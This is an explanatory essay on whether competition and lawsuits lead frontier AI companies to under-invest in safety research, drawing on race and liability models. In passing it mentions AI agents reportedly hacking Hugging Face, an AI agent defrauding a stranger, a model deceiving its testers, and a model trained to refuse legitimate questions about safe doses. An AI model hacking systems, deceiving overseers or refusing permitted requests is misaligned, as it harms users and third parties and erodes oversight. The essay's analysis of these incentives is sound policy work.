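# Do competition and lawsuits lead AI companies to under-invest in safety research?

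## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable AI models. They fund capability research, which makes models more powerful, and safety research, which studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Critics, former employees and some economists say that the companies under-invest in safety research. They argue that boards and executives give more weight to market position and legal exposure than to the concerns of their own safety staff when they set budgets.

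The complaint became more prominent in 2026. In September, researchers told NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of them fear that executives will choose profits over safety, and several employees feel that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. The sources are anonymous, their fears are mostly about future decisions, and no budget figures accompany them. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and cited a recent model whose training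 the company had delayed to allow for more security.

### Three claims in one

The complaint runs together three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that competition lowers safety investment. Researchers and computing power used for safety are not available for the next model, and a rival may launch while a company is still testing. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and says that developers must outpace competitors to earn a profit on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that the top companies should stop putting their vast computing power into improving models, which goes further than asking for a bigger safety budget.

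Another claim is that the fear of lawsuits distorts safety investment, which could mean increasing it or reducing it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to find risks and build protections before release. But a company that studies a danger also creates a record of what it knew, which an opponent may use in court. Fear of lawsuits could therefore increase spending on filters while discouraging the research that would reveal what the filters miss.

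The remaining claim is that executives discount warnings from safety staff, whatever the safety budget. A company with no serious rival could do this, and a company facing fierce competition could fund its safety teams well and still launch a product over their objections.

How competition and lawsuits affect safety research depends partly on who makes decisions within a company. Executives set budgets and release dates, and the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The legal department advises on what the company might have to pay for and may review what researchers put in writing. Safety teams test models and make recommendations, but people above them usually decide on funding and launches.

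### What counts as safety research

Safety research includes work on harms that no customer has yet complained of. This distinguishes it from product safeguards, which are the filters, age checks and monitoring that protect a product already on sale. A safeguard often starts as a research result, but a company can spend heavily on moderating its chatbot while learning little about how its next model might deceive its testers.

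Companies use "safety" more broadly. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei defined it to cover preventing the development of chemical and biological weapons, as well as user wellness, child safety and election integrity. All of these may be worth funding, but a budget that combines them cannot show how much money went to research.

It is harder to distinguish safety research from work that makes a product better. Training a model to follow instructions is one example. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, so a user who types a question may get back a list of further questions. Developers then collect examples of good answers, ask people to rate the model's attempts, and train it towards the answers that people prefer. This makes the model more likely to do what its user means, and developers use the same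 method to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Such training is safety work by any ordinary reading, but it is also much of what turned language models into products that companies could sell.

The same spending can produce a large or small reported safety budget, depending on whether the company counts this training as safety research. It helps to ask whether the company would have paid for the training even if nobody had worried about harm. If so, the spending is weak evidence of how the company treats safety when it conflicts with sales.

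### Too little compared with what

"Too little" needs a benchmark, and people who argue about AI companies use at least three.

From society's point of view, a company under-invests in safety research if spending another dollar on it would prevent more than a dollar of harm, no matter who would suffer that harm. The company's own long-run interest is a narrower standard, which counts only the harm that comes back to the company through lawsuits, lost customers, or regulation. A third standard is what the company told the public, its investors, or a government it would do, for instance in its safety framework, the rules it publishes for testing its models and responding if they prove dangerous.

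A hypothetical company illustrates how far these can differ. It has a research budget of $3 billion and bears a quarter of the cost of any harm its models cause. Each additional $100 million it spends on safety research prevents less harm than the last.

| Safety research | Total harm prevented | Part the company would have paid for |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | $1,000 million | $250 million |
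| Second $100 million | $600 million | $150 million |
| Third $100 million | $320 million | $80 million |
| Fourth $100 million | $160 million | $40 million |
| Fifth $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |

Suppose the company spends $200 million on safety research. That is the best amount for its own long-run interest, because the third $100 million would save it only $80 million. The best amount for society is $400 million, because the third and fourth $100 million would each prevent more harm than they cost. If the company promised to spend 5% of its research budget, or $150 million, it has done more than it promised, but if it promised 10%, it is $100 million short.

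If a rival then announces a launch, the executives might cut safety research to $100 million to free staff for their own launch. This would save $100 million but expose the company to $150 million of avoidable losses. That is a different failing, and shareholders would have as much reason to object as anyone else.

Nobody can fill in the middle column for a real company, since much of the harm would come from systems that do not exist yet. It is far easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, provided that they were clear and its accounts are honest. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May, uses a looser standard. It aims to drive private and public investment so that safety research "keeps pace" with advances in capability. This is a sensible goal if risk grows with capability, but a company could keep pace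 after starting with too little safety research, or fall behind because its capability budget had grown sharply.

### Costs that fall on other people

The gap between the two right-hand columns of the table is an externality, which is a cost that someone's decision imposes on other people. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves money, while the pollution harms people downstream. This can happen even when the owner is well informed and means no harm.

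Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts. They write that markets may create "a mismatch between company incentives and socially optimal levels" of risk mitigation. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product.

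Bengio and colleagues say competition makes the problem worse because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Governments that treat AI as a strategic asset may face the same choice between speed and safety. Several developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these work over time.

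The claim is a conditional statement about incentives. It gives good reason to expect that companies left alone will spend less on safety research than would be best for society. It does not estimate how much less, or establish whether companies neglect their own long-run interests or break their promises.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is the usual way to make a company bear such costs. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care. A company owes that duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Frontier developers therefore already risk considerable liability if they are negligent and their systems injure people or damage property.

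Negligence is the important condition. Under strict liability a company would pay for the harm however careful it had been, but the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose this on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, a victim must prove carelessness, which according to the magazine Noema means proving that the developer failed to adopt a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A precaution that nobody has invented yet cannot be well established, so this rule gives companies a stronger reason to install known safeguards than to look for new ones. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, much as it has in computer security. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because responsibility is divided among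 those who develop a model, build on it, deploy it and use it.

Lawsuits might affect research as well as products because of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. An internal study of a danger can then become evidence that the company knew about it. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

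Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court if they were made for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, and it does not apply if the client sought the advice to commit a crime or fraud. A company may be tempted to involve its lawyers early in a safety study, hoping that privilege will cover the results.

### The case that customers and courts already punish unsafe products

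People who reject the claim usually argue that an unsafe product is bad for business. Amodei told her Stanford audience that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from other businesses, that businesses are averse to risk, and that none of them wants a model that invents facts or produces harmful answers. Fortune (2026) also reports that Anthropic's safety-first positioning has reassured corporate buyers.

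The argument is strongest for harms that the buyer would notice. A bank has good reason to pay for a chatbot that won't embarrass it, but less reason to pay for research into whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. Daniela Amodei said that safety and business were entirely aligned until "pretty recently", but that models now improve so fast that the tension is about time. She said Anthropic had held back a powerful model that its customers wanted. Her brother Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), and added that Anthropic's safety work makes that pressure even harder to bear. He also said he thinks Anthropic does more of this work than other companies, so he was partly promoting the company as well as admitting to the pressure.

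The other check is the courts. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, wants product liability rather than a system of government approvals to discipline AI companies. He told Bloomberg that product safety is a basic obligation, and that companies should not demand exemptions from antitrust law or liability in return for meeting it, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). On liability he agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission who is not a natural ally of his. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government will not be a "liability shield" for the AI companies, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). Trump wrote in a post that the government already has "tremendous" criminal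 and regulatory power over them, as quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026).

Most of this is about who should answer for harm. It counts against the claim of under-investment only if the prospect of being sued is large and near enough to change what companies spend today, which is an empirical question. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, doubts that the prospect is large and near enough. He wants companies to be liable, but he recalls telling the US Senate in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Senator Josh Hawley answered at that hearing that the threat of a suit is a powerful tool long before any verdict.

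### What each kind of evidence could show

Economic models are the natural starting point for studying the effect of competition. A model derives what profit-seeking companies would do from stated assumptions, so it can show whether rivalry must lower safety spending or does so only in some circumstances, such as when buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. It cannot show which circumstances hold in the AI industry. Experiments are closer to real behaviour because researchers put people in a race for a prize, vary the pressure, and watch whether they become less cautious, but the players have far less at stake than an executive does.

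Researchers can measure what companies put into safety research in money, staff and computing power, and what they produce in published papers, though it is hard to decide what counts as safety research. To tell whether companies are doing too little, researchers also need a benchmark. They need a comparison over time or between companies to tell whether competition is the reason.

For lawsuits, the best comparisons come from industries that have faced liability for decades, where researchers can check whether innovation and safety effort rose or fell as the legal risk changed. These findings apply to AI only to the extent that its harms are as easy to trace. Court records from technology companies are more direct evidence, because discovery brings out documents that employees wrote for each other. But lawyers choose which documents to put before a judge, and a complaint contains one side's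 allegations.

Researchers can test a company's promises against its documents and decisions, which can also provide evidence against the claim. If a company gives up revenue to finish its safety work, that is better evidence of its priorities than any policy statement, provided it would otherwise have earned that revenue.

Accounts from safety staff are the most direct evidence of what happens to warnings. However, the people who resign or talk to reporters are not a random sample of their colleagues, and those who raise a warning may never hear how executives discussed it. Executives may also have been right to overrule a warning. Showing that they gave it too little weight requires either the reasons they recorded at the time or a pattern across many warnings.

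## What economic models of competition predict

Formal work on AI races starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how developers may sacrifice safety to finish first. Later models add more companies, hidden progress and paying customers, and some lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Why a race can lower safety spending

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and the loser gets nothing. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the market for both. Either company can speed up by moving staff and computing power from safety research to capability research. If only one does, its chance of winning rises to 60%. Each company that speeds up adds five percentage points to the chance of disaster.

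A company's expected gain is the chance of avoiding disaster, times its chance of winning, times $100 billion:

| | Rival stays careful | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays careful | $45 billion | $34 billion |
| Company speeds up | $51 billion | $40 billion |

Each company does better by speeding up, whatever its rival does. Both therefore speed up, and each can expect $40 billion instead of the $45 billion it could have expected if neither had sped up. This happens because a company gets the full benefit of improving its own odds, while both companies bear the added danger. The calculation does not include harm to the public.

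Each company is doing the best it can against its rival, but both invest less in safety research than they would if they could decide together. Many of the models use this joint choice as their benchmark, which is less demanding than what would be best for society.

The result depends on how much danger speeding up adds and how much the loser keeps. If speeding up added 20 percentage points to the danger, a company that did it alone could expect only $42 billion, so it would stay careful. If the loser kept a business worth $60 billion, a company with a careful rival could expect $72 billion from staying careful and $71.4 billion from speeding up. Armstrong and his colleagues represented the loser's position with "enmity", which is how much a competitor would mind a rival's victory compared with a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model and notes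 that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if coming first is not especially valuable, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy it depends on.

### More companies, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. The model assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable, and that unsafe development might cause a catastrophe, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the firm's arrival at AGI.

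As more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. In a crowded race, a careful firm has a good chance of losing to a less careful one, so it has less reason to spend on safety.

Firms keep racing once there are enough of them, even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, meaning that the probability-weighted losses exceed the probability-weighted gains. Dziuda's explanation is that a firm that drops out gives up its chance at the prize but would still be hit by a catastrophe its rivals caused. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which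 firms invest as fast as possible despite an expected loss.

The number of firms also determines whether extra resources help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it raises the risk of catastrophe only above the same critical number of firms. Below that number, more computing power can lower the risk because firms can invest in safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

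The model could also explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. A firm trapped in such a race would benefit from a rule that binds every competitor. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms' calls for regulation "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint". The warnings are therefore compatible with self-interest, but this does not show that the companies are racing at a loss, which depends on how large they think the danger is.

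### When danger makes companies hold back

A large enough danger can also stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

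What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as the changing risk they actually face. Let *g* be the pace of safety knowledge as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. There are two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

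upper cutoff = (1 − *g*) × *α*

Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace when they start level, because either would do better by racing. Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing cannot be sustained, and restraint can last. Between the two cutoffs, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in this middle range. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would prefer to keep to a safe pace. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when safety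 progresses at close to their top speed.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because companies use models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of an advance only after a delay. If a firm breaks a shared pace and races in secret, it builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay before rivals can respond. With *g* = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead is three months of development at full speed. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests companies' models, monitor their research from inside the company.

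Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion is more hopeful than that of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which holds that even an existential danger would not restrain the competitors. The two differ partly on whether slowing down reduces the danger. For Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends on the most capable AI model, so a leader that slows down makes the world safer until its rival catches up. A company with several close rivals can do much less to reduce the danger this way. Firms in their model also cannot choose how much to spend on safety research, because safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. The model therefore explains why capability might outrun safety research, but explains less about the size of safety budgets.

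### A race with numbers

The most detailed calculation comes from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three companies pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among three uses:

customers + capability research + safety research = 100%

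At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the period lasts 18 months. Each company's total computing power doubles every six months.

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe might occur at a given moment:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*)

*F* is the model's capability, and speed is how fast *F* is rising. The first term in the brackets, *h*(*F*), is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which accumulates for as long as the model is in use. The second term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

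A company that slows down therefore knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the added knowledge outweighs the drawback of the extra months.

A cut in capability research delays the end of the period by less than one might expect. If *T* is the number of months it takes and *x* is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, then

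*e*^(*γT*) = 1 + (50% / *x*)^0.5 × (*e*^(18*γ*) − 1)

where *γ* is a growth rate at which research capacity doubles every 12 months. Over 18 months, capacity grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% multiplies this by the square root of 2, which gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. Capacity that doubles every year takes 22.1 months to grow 3.59-fold. Halving the research share thus costs only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and the slower company has more of it for the later stages.

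### Two reasons to go too fast

Gan separates two forces that make companies go faster than they would if they decided together. One is the contest for a commercial prize. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, up from one third when all three are level. The other is the shared hazard. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three own, but each company ignores the danger it creates for the others when it chooses its speed.

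A month's delay costs a company 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from getting its money later and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize. A company that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing down together. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by the whole industry would remove at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, of cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, all three arrive later together and their odds don't change. The delay then costs each company only 0.25%, so it needs to remove only 0.25% of cumulative hazard, a threshold 33 times lower.

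| Situation | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
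| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule that extends 18 months to 69 nearly halts capability research. A rule that allows a delay of only a year achieves much less.

Ending the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. The contest's share is smaller if the calculation starts with the other force, each company's failure to count all of the hazard its own research adds. If companies counted all of it while still competing for the prize, the chance would fall from 75% to 33%, and ending the contest would then account for only 39% of the total reduction. The two forces multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. It averages 65% over the two orders.

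Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single company adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the drop under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more optimistic about such commitments, because rivals in their model respond to a credible commitment by slowing down. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize is small enough.

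Forcing companies to do more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, but companies respond by doing more capability research, which offsets part of the benefit. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Capability research rises from 50% to 75%, because safer development makes speed less dangerous. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to leave the pace of the race unchanged for the same reason.

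The two new shares add up to 100%, so nothing remains for customers. In the model, the companies can do this because service revenue does not count towards their goal. Real companies need that revenue to pay for computing power, so the calculation probably overstates how much a company would speed up in response to a safety requirement.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan presents the figures as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is also an assumption. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing companies settle on that share, so the model is not evidence that real companies race this hard.

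Other inputs change the results considerably. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. In that case, the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. Halving the strength of the contest cuts the racing companies' research share to about 8%. If companies learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to danger, so they would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

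If the full-speed risk of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no contest, however strong or weak, reproduces the 50% share, because impatience and the shared hazard already push companies above 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, but he argues that it should be higher in a full-speed takeoff. The calculation also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

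Companies in a race go faster than they would under a common rule as long as slowing down reduces the hazard, and reduces it more the faster they are going. This finding is more robust than the figures of 18 and 69 months, which deserve little weight as forecasts.

### When competition raises safety spending

All of these models assume that safety slows a company down and brings it no advantage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers a loss of reputation or a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer, though each further round helps less.

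An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. It counts this as a gain, although for the industry as a whole it is largely a transfer. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In Tsoy's equations, the value of lower accident costs to one firm exceeds their value to the industry by a factor of

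(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of firms and *γ*, which here runs from 0 to 1, measures how similar their products are. With four firms and *γ* = 0.5, the factor is 2. If the accident rate halves each time the amount of safety training doubles, each firm ends up with about 41% more safety training than would be best for the industry. The desire to take business from rivals makes Gan's companies less safe and Tsoy's firms safer, because speed wins customers in one model and safety wins them in the other.

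Adding competitors does not always help, however. Each firm invests less in safety as the number of firms grows, because profits shrink and a safer chatbot is worth less to each firm. Industry profit is also a low benchmark because it leaves out the benefit to consumers. Unless competition is strong enough, firms may still spend less than would be best if that benefit were included.

The provider has weaker incentives than the agencies. Its safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but it has to recover the cost through fees it negotiates with each firm separately, and it captures only part of the benefit. The firms might collectively be willing to pay for more safety training, but they do not end up doing so because each negotiates separately. Tsoy argues that having several providers would lower the fees without changing how much they invest, if customers cannot switch easily.

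Frontier AI companies are the providers in this model, so they are the ones that may underinvest in safety, even when competition in the model encourages it. Tsoy also considers only ordinary errors and misuse, not catastrophes.

### Launching too early or waiting too long

Competition can also affect when a company releases a model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to launch now or to test privately first and perhaps launch later. Neither knows whether its technology is safe. An unsafe launch can cause a catastrophe, after which the firm can withdraw the product to prevent further harm. The firm pays for only part of the harm it causes. Whichever firm launches first gets a larger share of the market.

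That advantage can lead both firms to launch before they have finished testing, even when both would earn more by waiting. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because similar technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together. Launching early is most profitable when the rival's product also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival to beat. A firm may also launch only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and his colleagues describe as a fear of missing out.

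Similarity can also lead firms to wait too long instead. If private testing is unreliable, a rival's launch is the best available test of a firm's own technology, so each firm has a reason to let the other go first and learn from what happens. One or both may hold back even when launching together would maximize their joint profit. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from launching too early to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that nobody would launch early anyway.

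The firms lose money by waiting too long, but the delay may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm to society is large, it is generally best that neither firm launches early. Their model is about testing and release dates, so it bears on safety research only indirectly. It also lets firms withdraw an unsafe technology after one period, so it fits a faulty product better than an irreversible disaster.

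### Why the models disagree

The chance of catastrophe depends heavily on the size of the prize for commercial leadership. In Gan's main case, that prize makes up half of what the companies stand to gain, and they get the rest whoever leads. If it made up a quarter, racing companies would put only 8.4% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it made up three quarters, they would put all the computing power not used for safety research into capability research, and the chance would be 81%. Companies act on what they expect to win, so the belief that the first company to build AGI will dominate the world economy is dangerous even if it is wrong.

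The models also differ over who bears the harm. Tsoy's agencies bear the harm from their own accidents, whereas companies in a race to AGI lose at most what they own, even if a catastrophe would hurt many other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain restraint more easily if they took any of society's losses into account.

The choice between Tsoy's model and the racing models depends mainly on whether the spending addresses failures that customers would notice, where Tsoy's fits better, or dangers they would miss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this distinction, arguing that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident while they neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks. If that is right, a frontier company under competitive pressure could spend more on product safeguards while cutting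 its safety research.

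## What economic models of liability predict

Economists first modelled liability for drivers, polluters and manufacturers. In the simplest model, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The threat of lawsuits should then raise safety spending to the level best for society. This result depends on several conditions, most of which don't hold for research into the most serious dangers of AI.

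### Why liability should raise safety spending

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard argument. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under strict liability, a company pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so the level of care that minimizes its total cost also minimizes society's. Under a negligence rule, it pays for the harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the level of care that is best for society, the company will meet that standard because falling short would cost it more.

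Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how large the harm was. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care was best and observe how much the company took. The negligence standard leaves out precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. Much safety research has the same problem. A court can see that a chatbot had no age check, but it would struggle to decide how many researchers should have been studying deception two years earlier.

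This is one reason to prefer strict liability for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. He argues that negligence law cannot hold developers liable for behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

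In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) disagrees, arguing that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer that defended itself by saying it could not have reduced the danger would invite punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. If he is right, negligence law covers more than the simple economic model suggests.

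### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a company can spend $10 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1.0% to 0.5%. The benefit to society is 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million, which is 50 times the cost. But if the company has only $1 billion to lose, it saves 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million, and so loses money on the measure. The measure would pay for itself only if the company had at least $2 billion to lose.

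Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this cap weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one. The problem affects large businesses too, so an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it would never have to pay for most of them.

A negligence rule makes the problem less severe because a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability, whereas under strict liability more care only reduces the chance that it has to pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose from three safety programmes. The last two columns below show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss.

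| Safety programme | Price | Chance of harm | Total cost to society | Total cost to company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the company would choose the basic one. If a negligence rule required the advanced programme, the company would adopt it, because paying $50 million to be free of liability is cheaper than the $60 million total it would face by staying with the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. It would not adopt the comprehensive programme even if the courts required it, because that would cost $200 million.

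Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programmes. With his figures, however, the incentive is large enough to make the company adopt the comprehensive one only if it has at least $30 billion to lose. The threshold under strict liability is $37.5 billion, so negligence reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The cap has no effect when a very large company faces an ordinary injury claim, so if such a company neglects everyday harms, the cap is not the reason. Suppose a company with $500 billion to lose expects to pay ten claims a year of $20 million each, and a $10 million safeguard would prevent half of the injuries. The safeguard would save the company $100 million in claims, which is also its full value to society. This company could even pay for the $100 billion harm in the first example.

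The cap matters most for catastrophes and for small firms. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, because early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. Many of these providers also limit their liability to customers in their terms of service.

Liability can encourage recklessness after a disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it. Ramakrishnan warns that a frontier company in financial distress might race even faster.

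### When the company can pay but may not have to

Even a company with ample assets will give less weight to a harm if victims may fail to prove their case or if payment is many years away. Suppose victims have a one in four chance of winning and would be paid in ten years without interest, and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year. Each dollar of harm then costs the company less than 10 cents today.

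Proof is difficult partly because a victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. Weil thinks this is a serious obstacle because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof when a whole group of victims would otherwise get nothing, as they did in asbestos cases. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, found that incentives are best when payment is proportional to the probability of causation, so a developer with a 30% chance of having caused a harm would pay for 30% of it.

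Difficulty of proof can also give developers an incentive to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which is a more dangerous way to release it. When an attacker uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may show it. If the weights are public, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. A negligence rule partly offsets this incentive, because a jury could find that publishing the weights was careless.

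Immunity would remove the legal incentive to invest in safety, while unsettled law can make a company either too careless or too cautious. Negligence law offers little protection against purely financial losses, so a developer might expect to pay nothing if its AI agent defrauded a stranger. But a developer that feared liability for every misuse of medical information might train its model to refuse questions about safe doses, even from people with good reasons to ask.

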